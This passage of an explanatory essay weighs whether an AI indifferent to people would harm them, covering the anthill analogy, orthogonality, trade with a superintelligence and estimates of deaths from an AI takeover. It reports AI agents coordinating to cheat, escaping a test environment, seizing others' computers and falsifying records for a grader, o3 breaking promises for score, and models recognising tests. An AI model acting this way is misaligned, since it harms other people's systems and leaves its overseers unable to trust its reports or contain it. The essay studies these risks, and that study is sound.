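3. An agent whose goal gives those things no weight will sacrifice any amount of them for any gain, however small.

So an effective agent can do great harm to beings it doesn't hate. Its feelings about them play no part in the argument.

The third premise follows from what it means to maximise something. Stuart Russell gave a mathematical version in 2014, in which a system that optimises a quantity depending on only some features of the world will often push the other features to extreme values. If a driverless car's only goal is to reach the airport quickly, it will drive at top speed, however uncomfortable that is for its passengers or dangerous for pedestrians.

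The ant analogy refutes the claim that there is no danger without malice. The ants drown because their hill is on the site and the builder gives them no weight, while ants a mile away are unharmed. The drowned ants also had no say in the plans, whereas people write the objectives of AI systems and will want to include their own interests. The analogy doesn't show how likely developers are to omit something important or give it too little weight.

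### How much concern is enough

A simple calculation gives an idea of how little is too little. A planner has to choose the height of a dam, h, in metres. The site allows at most 20. The dam produces 10h units of power and does h² units of flooding damage, because a higher dam floods a wider area as well as a deeper one. The planner picks the height that maximises

10h − w × h²,

where w is its concern for whatever the water covers. Each extra metre adds 10 units of power. At height h it also adds damage that the planner counts as about 2wh. The planner keeps building until the two are equal, at h = 5/w, or until it reaches the 20-metre limit.

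| Concern (w) | Best height without a limit (5/w) | Height built | Power | Flooding damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |

The planner with w = 0.1 cares about the valley but builds the same dam as the planner that doesn't care at all. In this example, concern for the valley changes the plan only when w is above 0.25. Showing that an AI gives people's interests some weight is therefore not enough to show that it will treat them better than an AI that gives those interests none.

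A planner with only slight concern becomes more dangerous as it gains power. If better engineering raised the limit from 20 metres to 100, the planner with w = 0.1 would build to 50 metres, and the damage would rise from 400 to 2,500, even though its values had not changed. The planners with more concern would build the same dams as before.

Even the most careful planner in the table drowns an anthill 3 metres above the river. It weighs the total damage, so it will sacrifice any particular anthill if the electricity is worth more. Human planners make similar trade-offs when people are in the way. China's Three Gorges Dam forced more than a million people to move, though its builders had nothing against them and paid compensation.

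These results depend on the planner maximising power. A planner that aimed for only 50 units would build 5 metres high, even if it gave the valley no weight.

### Facebook's clicks

A real example came up in the 2019 argument about the coffee robot between Russell and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Facebook had once chosen what to show people partly by maximising clickthrough, the share of viewers who click on an item. Suppose 4% of people click on an honest headline and 6% click on a misleading one. A system that maximises clicks will show the misleading headline, even if most people who click feel cheated, because their disappointment is not part of the objective.

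LeCun himself raised the case as an example of people correcting an objective. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthrough several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared.

Russell said this proved his own point. LeCun had argued that only very stupid people would give a very powerful machine the wrong objective. Facebook's system was not especially intelligent, but it was powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and capable engineers had given it the wrong objective. Russell thought it fortunate that they could reset the objective. He added that the new one was presumably fixed too, and that the system belonged to a corporation whose own fixed objective was profit.

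LeCun found the story unremarkable. People revise laws and contracts in the same way, and he thought the problem had little to do with AI in particular.

The case refutes the idea that only fools choose bad objectives, and it supports LeCun's view that people can fix such objectives. But the software had no goal of its own that a new objective would interfere with, so the case is weak evidence about an AI that might resist correction.

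Correction also depends on somebody noticing the damage. Russell compared the problem to economic externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A government can measure a factory's pollution and tax it. It is much harder to measure how a system has changed what people believe or want, so a company could go years without knowing that its objective was wrong.

When LeCun claimed that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one, Russell asked him about climate change. It is a good example of enormous harm without malice, because oil companies set out to make a profit and nobody designed the warming. But it took more than a century and the cooperation of billions of customers, so it offers little guidance on how fast a machine could cause similar harm.

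### Pinker's charge that the stories refute themselves

Steven Pinker objects mainly to the stories people tell about AI with badly chosen goals. He describes several in the book extract in Popular Science. In one, which is close to the anthill example, an AI whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, indifferent to the people who drown. In another, an AI whose goal is to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip or, if it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, covers the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

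Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting". He argues that they assume humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

Pinker argues that engineers could not forget to give an intelligent machine good judgement, because intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means in context. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

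Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, developed the charge against the AI further. He imagines programmers telling an AI that plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a clear sign that it has. A superintelligence would already know its reasoning is fallible, since its information may be out of date and it often has to cut its calculations short. Loosemore argues that the story works only if the AI answers "I don't care", and that no coherent intelligence could give that answer while knowing it is fallible. He also predicts that such an AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

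### Understanding a wish and caring about it

The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A salesman may know that a customer would be better off with the cheaper phone and still sell the expensive one because he gets a larger commission. Similarly, people use contraception even though they know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children.

Whether "I don't care" is a mistake depends on what the AI is trying to do. If its goal is to find out what makes people happy and bring it about, the programmers' protest is strong evidence that its plan is wrong, and an intelligent AI would change the plan. Loosemore's argument is sound for an AI like that. But if the goal is to maximise the number of smiles a camera detects, the protest is evidence only of what the programmers wanted, which doesn't affect how many smiles the camera detects.

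Loosemore quotes an earlier version of this dispute, between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. Hibbard asked how an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that people who ask this are imagining a ghost in the machine, a well-meaning being that reads its own code and reinterprets it wherever the programmers have made a mistake. In an actual machine, the code determines which outcomes the AI prefers, and there is no second set of preferences to correct it.

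Pinker's point about conflicting goals has the same weakness. An intelligent system balances only the goals it has. The planner with w = 0 could write an excellent report on every creature in the valley and still choose a height of 20 metres, because that is the right answer to the problem it is solving.

### What testing can reveal

Pinker's complaint about the humans is harder to answer, because engineers do test what they build. They would very probably notice a household robot that shot at light bulbs. He adds that AI develops in small steps, like other technologies, and quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Pinker takes this as a description of AI research, but Russell did not think the field had reached that point. In the 2019 exchange, Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would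 build machines that don't share human values, and Russell answered that people were doing so "all the time".

An untested system can become powerful without anyone putting it in charge of everything. Companies give AI more work and more access a little at a time, and each step can look reasonable.

The dam example also shows how a careful test can fail. Suppose developers first test the four planners on a stream where no dam can be higher than 5 metres. All four build to 5, so the planner that cares most about the valley gets the same result as the one that doesn't care at all. They behave differently only when they get a larger site. The developers could move to larger sites gradually, but by the time a difference appears, the careless planners are already flooding more land.

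Unlike a bridge under inspection, some language models can recognise a test and might behave differently during it. Testing should catch nearly all the crude blunders in Pinker's examples, so there is good reason not to take those examples literally. It is much less reliable at catching harms that nobody measures, or that appear only once a system has more power than it had in the test.

### Language models and the literal-minded genie

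In the talk published by Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski compared the AI in these stories to a folklore genie, which grants wishes in a "super-literal way" that people regret. The comparison suited a time when programmers expected to write an AI's goal in code before the AI understood much about the world, so any gap between the code and what they meant would have been there from the start.

Language models have made the case for expecting disaster from an AI that takes instructions too literally much weaker. A model given the instruction "Kill the light" in a conversation about going to bed will interpret it as a request to switch the light off. People can now state a goal in ordinary words and leave most of it unsaid, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text how people fill such gaps. Models still misread requests, but Pinker was largely right that the ability to interpret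 people would come with intelligence.

The remaining problem is that a model may not act on what it understands. Unlike the genie, which missed the meaning of the wish, the late version of OpenAI's o3 evidently understood its promise to a supervisor, but it mostly kept or broke the promise according to what it believed would score well.

Better understanding can even make the problem harder to detect, because a system that knows what its users want also knows what they would like to hear, and could use that to look obedient. But if training can get a model to aim at what people want, the same understanding means that no one will need to spell out every exception in advance.

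### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

The reply to Pinker assumes that a system could be extremely intelligent without caring about people. This is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in the same 2012 paper as instrumental convergence. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and claimed that almost any level of it could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The word "almost" allows for exceptions such as a mind that wanted above all to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

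Many chess programs look ahead through possible moves, score the positions they reach and choose the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same program will use all its skill to lose as quickly as possible. It is as capable as before, and nothing in its search would make it try to win again.

A language model has no separate list of scores that a programmer could reverse, and it learns much of what it knows and much of what it seems to value from the same text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew larger. So particular values may tend to accompany intelligence in systems trained on human writing, even if other combinations are possible. The thesis doesn't cover how likely any combination is.

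Cegłowski rejects the thesis because he thinks that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what intelligence means. He mentions a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that stares at its hands in despair when it learns that its purpose is to pass the butter. One strong piece of evidence for his view is that the only minds we know of that can discuss Shakespeare have many motives. But a mind with complex motives can still harm things it doesn't care about. Dam engineers love their children, worry about their reputations and enjoy music, but they still flood anthills. An AI with a hundred goals could do the same to people if none of those goals gave people enough weight.

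In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass humans and escape their control concerns general intelligence, which humans have and which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal. An argument that switches between the two is invalid.

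Someone who believes in the danger can answer by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. The argument is then valid, but it needs the uncertain premise that instrumental intelligence alone would be enough to overpower people. An officer who never asks whether a war is just can still win it, but an AI that could not rethink its goals might also be bad at rethinking its plans. Even an AI that could examine its goals might keep them, because it would have to judge them by the values it already had. Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, which is close to the point of the anthill analogy.

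**Moral insight.** Other critics expect intelligence to improve a mind's values. A 2019 essay published by Human Iterations argues that a mind good at science has to cope with radical changes in its understanding of the world. Suppose someone built a machine to collect gold, and defined gold as a substance that nothing can break into parts. When the machine learned that gold atoms have parts, it would have to work out what its goal now meant. The essay argues that minds with loose, adjustable values handle such discoveries best, so the most capable minds will also keep re-examining what they want. They might then converge on similar values, as scientists converge on similar theories.

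This is a serious objection to the idea that a superintelligence would keep one goal forever. But a mind can revise its values without coming to care about people, and the essay leaves open what much smarter minds would value. It also predicts that goals that begin as means will become ends in themselves, which is worrying because the most widely useful means include power and resources.

Even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would discover them, it might not act on them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in the United States for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. The gap between moral opinion and behaviour may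 be smaller in a machine without human appetites. Still, professional ethicists don't reliably do what they conclude is right, so it would be risky to depend on moral insight to make a machine safe.

### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

In one well-known story about a harmless goal with terrible results, an AI with the mathematical task of proving the Riemann hypothesis decides that it needs more computing power and takes over the Earth's resources to build it. Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. In a version that Bostrom used in 2014, the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

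The dam builder destroys the anthill as a side effect and has no use for the ants, while Minsky's machine takes what people depend on because those things are useful for its proof. In both stories, the goal is harmless in itself but gives no weight to those harmed in pursuing it.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without destroying the solar system. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, leaves no doubt that the 17-million-line proof is correct.

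This refutes the strongest form of the story, in which any AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would seize the world's resources in the process. Some people had expected something close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI capable of such a proof "is not one I'd want to meet".

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is more hopeful. Claude was a superhuman mathematician that people could leave to work unsupervised for weeks, and it showed no broad ambitions in the real world. For example, it didn't break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider thinks it was lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world, because people may now be able to use it for AI safety research.

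But the proof was a poor test of Minsky's idea. His machine seeks more resources because it doesn't have enough, while Anthropic evidently gave Claude all the computing power it needed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much that was. The proof therefore doesn't show whether Claude would have tried to take more if it had run short. Alpöge also guided the work, and nothing suggests that Claude could have taken over the world's computers if it had tried.

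Proofs are an unusually safe kind of goal as well. A computer can check every step, so an AI gains nothing by producing a proof that only looks right. Most of what people want from AI has no such check. Even for proofs, the computer checks only validity, so an AI gains nothing by making a proof easy to follow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians cannot yet tell whether it contains the new ideas they had hoped for, and will have to extract any themselves.

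Yudkowsky and Häggström regard the proof as a warning, even without a catastrophe, because of what it implies about AI's abilities. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI better at anything people can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Häggström thinks that skill at mathematics has much in common with skill at AI research. Williams considers this possible but suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects. An AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. These arguments concern what an AI might be able to do and are not evidence that it would use its abilities against people.

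An incident earlier in 2026 came closer to the situation Minsky imagined. OpenAI had given AI agents a set of computer-security tasks, some of which accidentally had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of their test environment, took over outside cloud computers and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the incident. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group.

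A flaw in the tasks triggered these agents' behavior, and they fell far short of taking over the Earth's resources. But they were stuck, while Claude apparently was not, and they took computers that belonged to other people. They also understood that they were breaking the rules, and falsified the records of what they had done because they expected an automated grader to reject solutions obtained by cheating.

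## Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone

Indifference can also mean leaving something alone. Dam builders flood the anthill on their site, but they don't search the country for other anthills, and ants in general are doing very well. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) explains that they scaled up counts from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter to whole habitats. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's soil contains 200 million tonnes (dry weight) of insects, mites and similar animals. Ants make up about a tenth of that weight.

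If AI treated people as people treat ants, we should expect many local disasters but not extinction. The huge number of ants is a little misleading, though, because ants belong to more than 14,000 species and humans to only one. A company that clears a forest may wipe out an ant species that lives nowhere else, probably without anyone noticing.

### Why ants survive people

Ants have survived partly because they need little that people want. Larger animals that competed with people for land, or that people wanted to eat, often did much worse. Settlers in New Zealand hunted the giant flightless birds called moa to extinction within about 200 years of arriving. An AI's needs would overlap with ours more than ants' needs do, because it would also use electricity, metals and land.

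Industry run by an indifferent AI could change conditions across the whole planet, not only near its building sites. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose AI-run industry started from today's level, doubled its energy use every year and generated the energy on Earth by nuclear fusion. After 13 years it would be using about 164,000 terawatts and heating the planet more than the Sun does. By the simplest physical estimate, doubling the heat that the Earth has to shed would raise its average temperature from about 15°C to about 70°C.

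Unlike ants, people could also be a threat. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than guarding against this forever. A commenter replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using little energy compared with what human bodies need. This reply is convincing for an AI that already controls the world, but not for one that is still fighting for control and has no guards to spare.

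### Trading with ants and with people

Unlike ants, people can offer an AI a deal. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at every job, so even a superintelligence might benefit from trading with people.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. To make a repair, the AI gives up 10 reports it could have written, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 5 reports for a repair, the AI gives up 5 reports instead of 10, and the person gets 5 reports for an hour's work instead of one. Economists call this comparative advantage. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 with an example about English cloth and Portuguese wine.

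People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, so it might work for $5. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass. At that rate it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which a human cleaner might charge $35 an hour to do.

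People don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a deal to them. If people could tell the ants in a house that there would be a plate of honey in the garden if they all left, both sides would benefit. People and AI can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails to show that AI wouldn't trade with people.

Grace also mentions that people may be in a weaker position than ants, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything that humans can. Grace replies that this may happen long after AI becomes powerful, and that even someone with no useful skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the other side the trouble of removing them. This is a good argument against the idea that a much less powerful side is useless, but it doesn't show how much that side would get in return.

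### Horses and tractors

Gains from trade don't guarantee anyone a living. In the example, the AI will never give more than 10 reports for a repair, because it can do the repair itself in the time it takes to write 10 reports. Suppose the land that feeds and houses the person could instead power enough computers to write 50 reports an hour. Even if the person worked day and night, the AI would gain at least 40 reports an hour by taking the land and letting the person starve. If the AI then became ten times faster at both jobs, a repair would still be worth only 10 reports to it, but the land would be worth 500 reports an hour.

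Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account of how tractors and engines reduced the need for draft horses, many of which went to slaughter. Much of the decline was probably gentler, because owners could breed fewer foals. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

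*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) argues that Ricardo's theory never applied to the horses, so they are not a counterexample to it. The theory compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse a bad offer. Horses could not refuse. If England had conquered Portugal instead of trading with it, the Portuguese might still have made the wine, but how well they lived would have depended on what the English wanted for them.

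The objection is correct, but it's not much comfort to people facing an AI that could take whatever it wanted. For generations, European colonists traded with Native Americans for furs, and both sides gained. But where the colonists wanted land for farms, they often took it.

People start in a much stronger position than horses did, because they own the land, the companies and the computers that AI runs on. In principle, they could live on rent and dividends even if their labour became worthless. But ownership helps them only while somebody enforces their property rights or the AI chooses to respect them. Trade gives an AI a good reason to cooperate with people as long as robbing them would be difficult or risky. That could matter a great deal in a world with many AIs, none of them dominant, but it offers little protection from an AI that could take everything with almost no effort or risk.

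### The price of sunlight

Most of the horses in rich countries today have owners who enjoy having them. Soares makes this point himself and accepts that people would be safe with an AI that liked having them around enough. Many people hope that even a slight liking would be enough, because sparing the Earth would take so little of a superintelligence's resources.

The most ambitious use of the Sun that people usually imagine is a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures all its light. Leaving a gap for the Earth would cost the AI only the light that now falls on our planet. The Earth blocks a disc of radius R, while at the Earth's distance, d, the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere. The Earth's share is therefore

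πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With R = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), but thinks it offers no reassurance. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 just because he can afford it. He might spend $77 on something, but he would do so because he wanted it, not because he could afford it. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

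This argument holds for a completely indifferent AI, but only if the AI always wants more energy. A less ambitious AI might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that a company would consider such an AI a failure and build another, and that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent.

He gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a program to find a secret piece of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model found a second fault and used it to start the program and make it print the text. The model was impressively persistent, but once the task was finished, it made no attempt to acquire anything else. Persistently pursuing a limited goal is different from having a goal that more energy would always help it achieve.

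### Whether slight concern would be enough

In a long comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano agreed that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but thought the chance was closer to 50% than 99%. He wanted Soares to talk about quantities. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The largest disadvantage of sparing people would be delay, because an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to expand its industry more carefully. Christiano guessed that this would delay it by about a month.

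An ambitious AI would lose access to some resources by delaying, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the loss at about one part in five billion each year, which works out to about one part in 60 billion for a month's delay.

When sparing people would take such a small share of an AI's resources, even a trivial preference for doing so can be enough. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano observed that human societies gladly spend far more than this on protecting the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it would care less about people than that.

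Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that didn't care at all, and that he hadn't thought much about one that cared slightly. But he gave two reasons for pessimism. He thinks getting an AI to care about people a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is nearly as hard as getting it to care about them properly. He also thinks an AI might care about something *like* people. Humans who set out to preserve a wilderness might decide to improve it by ending the suffering of the animals there. An AI with a mild fondness for humanity might make similar improvements and end up replacing the original people with an attractive copy.

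Soares's second reason identifies a gap in Christiano's argument. Even if sparing people takes few resources, an AI would do it only if its concern is for the people who already exist. Another commenter suggested that an AI might have this kind of concern if it learned from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no particular wish to create humans, but it would leave them alone because they already existed.

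Christiano's main worries are three causes of mass death that he thinks are each more likely than an indifferent AI using up what people need. If several AIs were at war, one that delayed a few days to spare people could lose a large share of everything. A relatively weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no safer way to win. An AI might also dislike people.

### How many people a takeover might kill

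In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated whether people would survive industrial expansion by a misaligned AI that had already taken effectively all power. He thought it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 80% likely that a small motive would be enough to save most of them. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. The motive might come from the AI's own preferences or from trade, for example if the AI expected to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI that has no motive to expand quickly, he estimated a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity.

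| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI that wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion does not kill everyone. In total, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of humanity killed is

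0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

All these figures are conditional on a takeover. Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely would put the chance of extinction from it at 2.5%.

Greenblatt calls his notes "low-effort", and his numbers are guesses with no data behind them. In the comments on Soares's essay, he had first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and he later lowered it to about 20%. One reader of the 2025 notes followed the same reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care at least slightly at 10% to 15%, while Greenblatt put it at 85%.

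That reader also described how an AI with slight concern for people might act. Suppose it loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people to use the Sun would lose it eight billion units and gain it only 1,000, so it would not do this. But it would still take all the other stars and leave people only what they needed to live. The reader thought this outcome very unlikely, because developers skilled enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover.

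Greenblatt doesn't think disagreements like this should much affect what people do, because even the survivors of a takeover would have lost control of the future. But most people care a lot about whether they and their families will live. The estimates also count against the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### No ant designed a human

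The largest difference between AI and the anthill analogy is that people design and train AI, whereas ants had no part in shaping humans. If ants had been able to choose what humans care about, humans would presumably care a lot about ants. Complete indifference from AI is therefore much less likely than the analogy suggests.

Language models also learn from human writing, nearly all of which takes for granted that killing people is wrong, and later training usually rewards them for being considerate. As a result, they normally talk and act as if people matter. GPT-4o, for example, refused to pursue a cure for cancer by giving everyone tumours. Such a system seems more likely to care about people than a mind with randomly chosen goals.

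Human concern has large gaps, however. Many people love animals, and our literature often sympathizes with them, but farmers kill around 80 billion land animals a year, and fishers kill enormous numbers of fish. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because they are useful to us, but few people would want to live like one. A model might learn both the sympathy and the exceptions to it. People have a better chance than chickens of receiving its concern, since human writing values them more, but that writing also contains many excuses for mistreating people.

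*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that training already makes some behaviour very reliable. A model will answer that 2 + 2 is 4 every time, but other behaviour, such as responding well to suicidal users, has sometimes gone badly wrong despite developers' efforts. The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could shape an AI's wants so that it wouldn't kill us.

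### The argument for expecting ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that today's language models are not ruthless but thinks this will change. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that a machine choosing its actions at random would never found a company or invent a new science, so an AI that does these things must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.

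An AI that imitates people is about as kind as the people it imitates. Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their ability from imitation, by learning to predict text. An AI that searches for whatever works lacks this restraint, and the search tends to turn mild aims into extreme ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying". The late version of o3 treated its promises somewhat like this.

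Byrnes then asks the reader to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with no new information from outside. Humanity did something similar when it went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone supplying the answers. To make comparable progress, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and they would need a way to select which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the only reliable test would be whether an idea helped achieve some objective. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would make up less and less of what they knew, and their kindness would fade as a result.

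A moderately optimistic commenter replied that developers could continue to train the models' character as they learned, so that it never became a negligible part of the whole. The models could also judge new ideas by their existing values, as people do. A doctor who learns a new technique normally uses it to treat patients and doesn't become any less concerned about them. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this would give us "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes doubted that the models' character would survive unlimited learning of this kind, and asked how the updates would work.

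Later events have made the choice between imitation and ruthlessness look less clear-cut. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Claude did, so simple imitation can't explain the proof, yet Claude wasn't ruthless while working on it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment were also language models, but they pursued a score ruthlessly. Finding one proof is still far short of inventing new sciences in a sealed box, so Byrnes could be right about more capable systems. His argument is a good reason to expect pressure towards ruthlessness as AI relies more on its own discoveries. It doesn't show that developers will be unable to counteract that pressure, and Byrnes says only that nobody yet knows how.

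### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton has proposed making AI care about people more than a typical person does. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he used his example of the baby that controls its mother and said developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", he said (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton also hopes that such an AI would protect people from other AIs that don't care about them (University of Toronto, *How should we live with AI?*).

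Hinton accepts that people will eventually lose control of AI, and his proposal is meant to make that loss survivable. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's, called this "the wrong way to frame it", according to ABC 17 News. Li wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. The disagreement is partly about values, since a baby has little say in its own life even when its mother is devoted to it. It's also about whether people can stay in charge of AI. Li's goal is more attractive if they can, but Hinton's proposal is for the case in which they can't.

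According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care in humans depends on body chemistry and brain mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring and might stop doing so if its incentives changed. Whether the caring is real matters less for safety than whether the protection would last. Evolution made maternal care fairly dependable over millions of years, and nobody has a tested method for building an equivalent into software.

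Hinton used to answer that an AI with maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code. In an interview published as TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that most mothers would likewise refuse to switch theirs off, because their children would suffer. Bostrom's argument that an AI has a reason to keep its final goals supports this, since an AI that really cared about people would want to go on caring.

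But Hinton has since become less sure. In October 2026 he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that surpass people and can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. He also doesn't think that today's AI has such a drive. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AIs' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". If he is right, developers would have to instil a mother's concern for people before an AI could protect its goals from being changed, because an AI that lacked this concern would then resist being given it.
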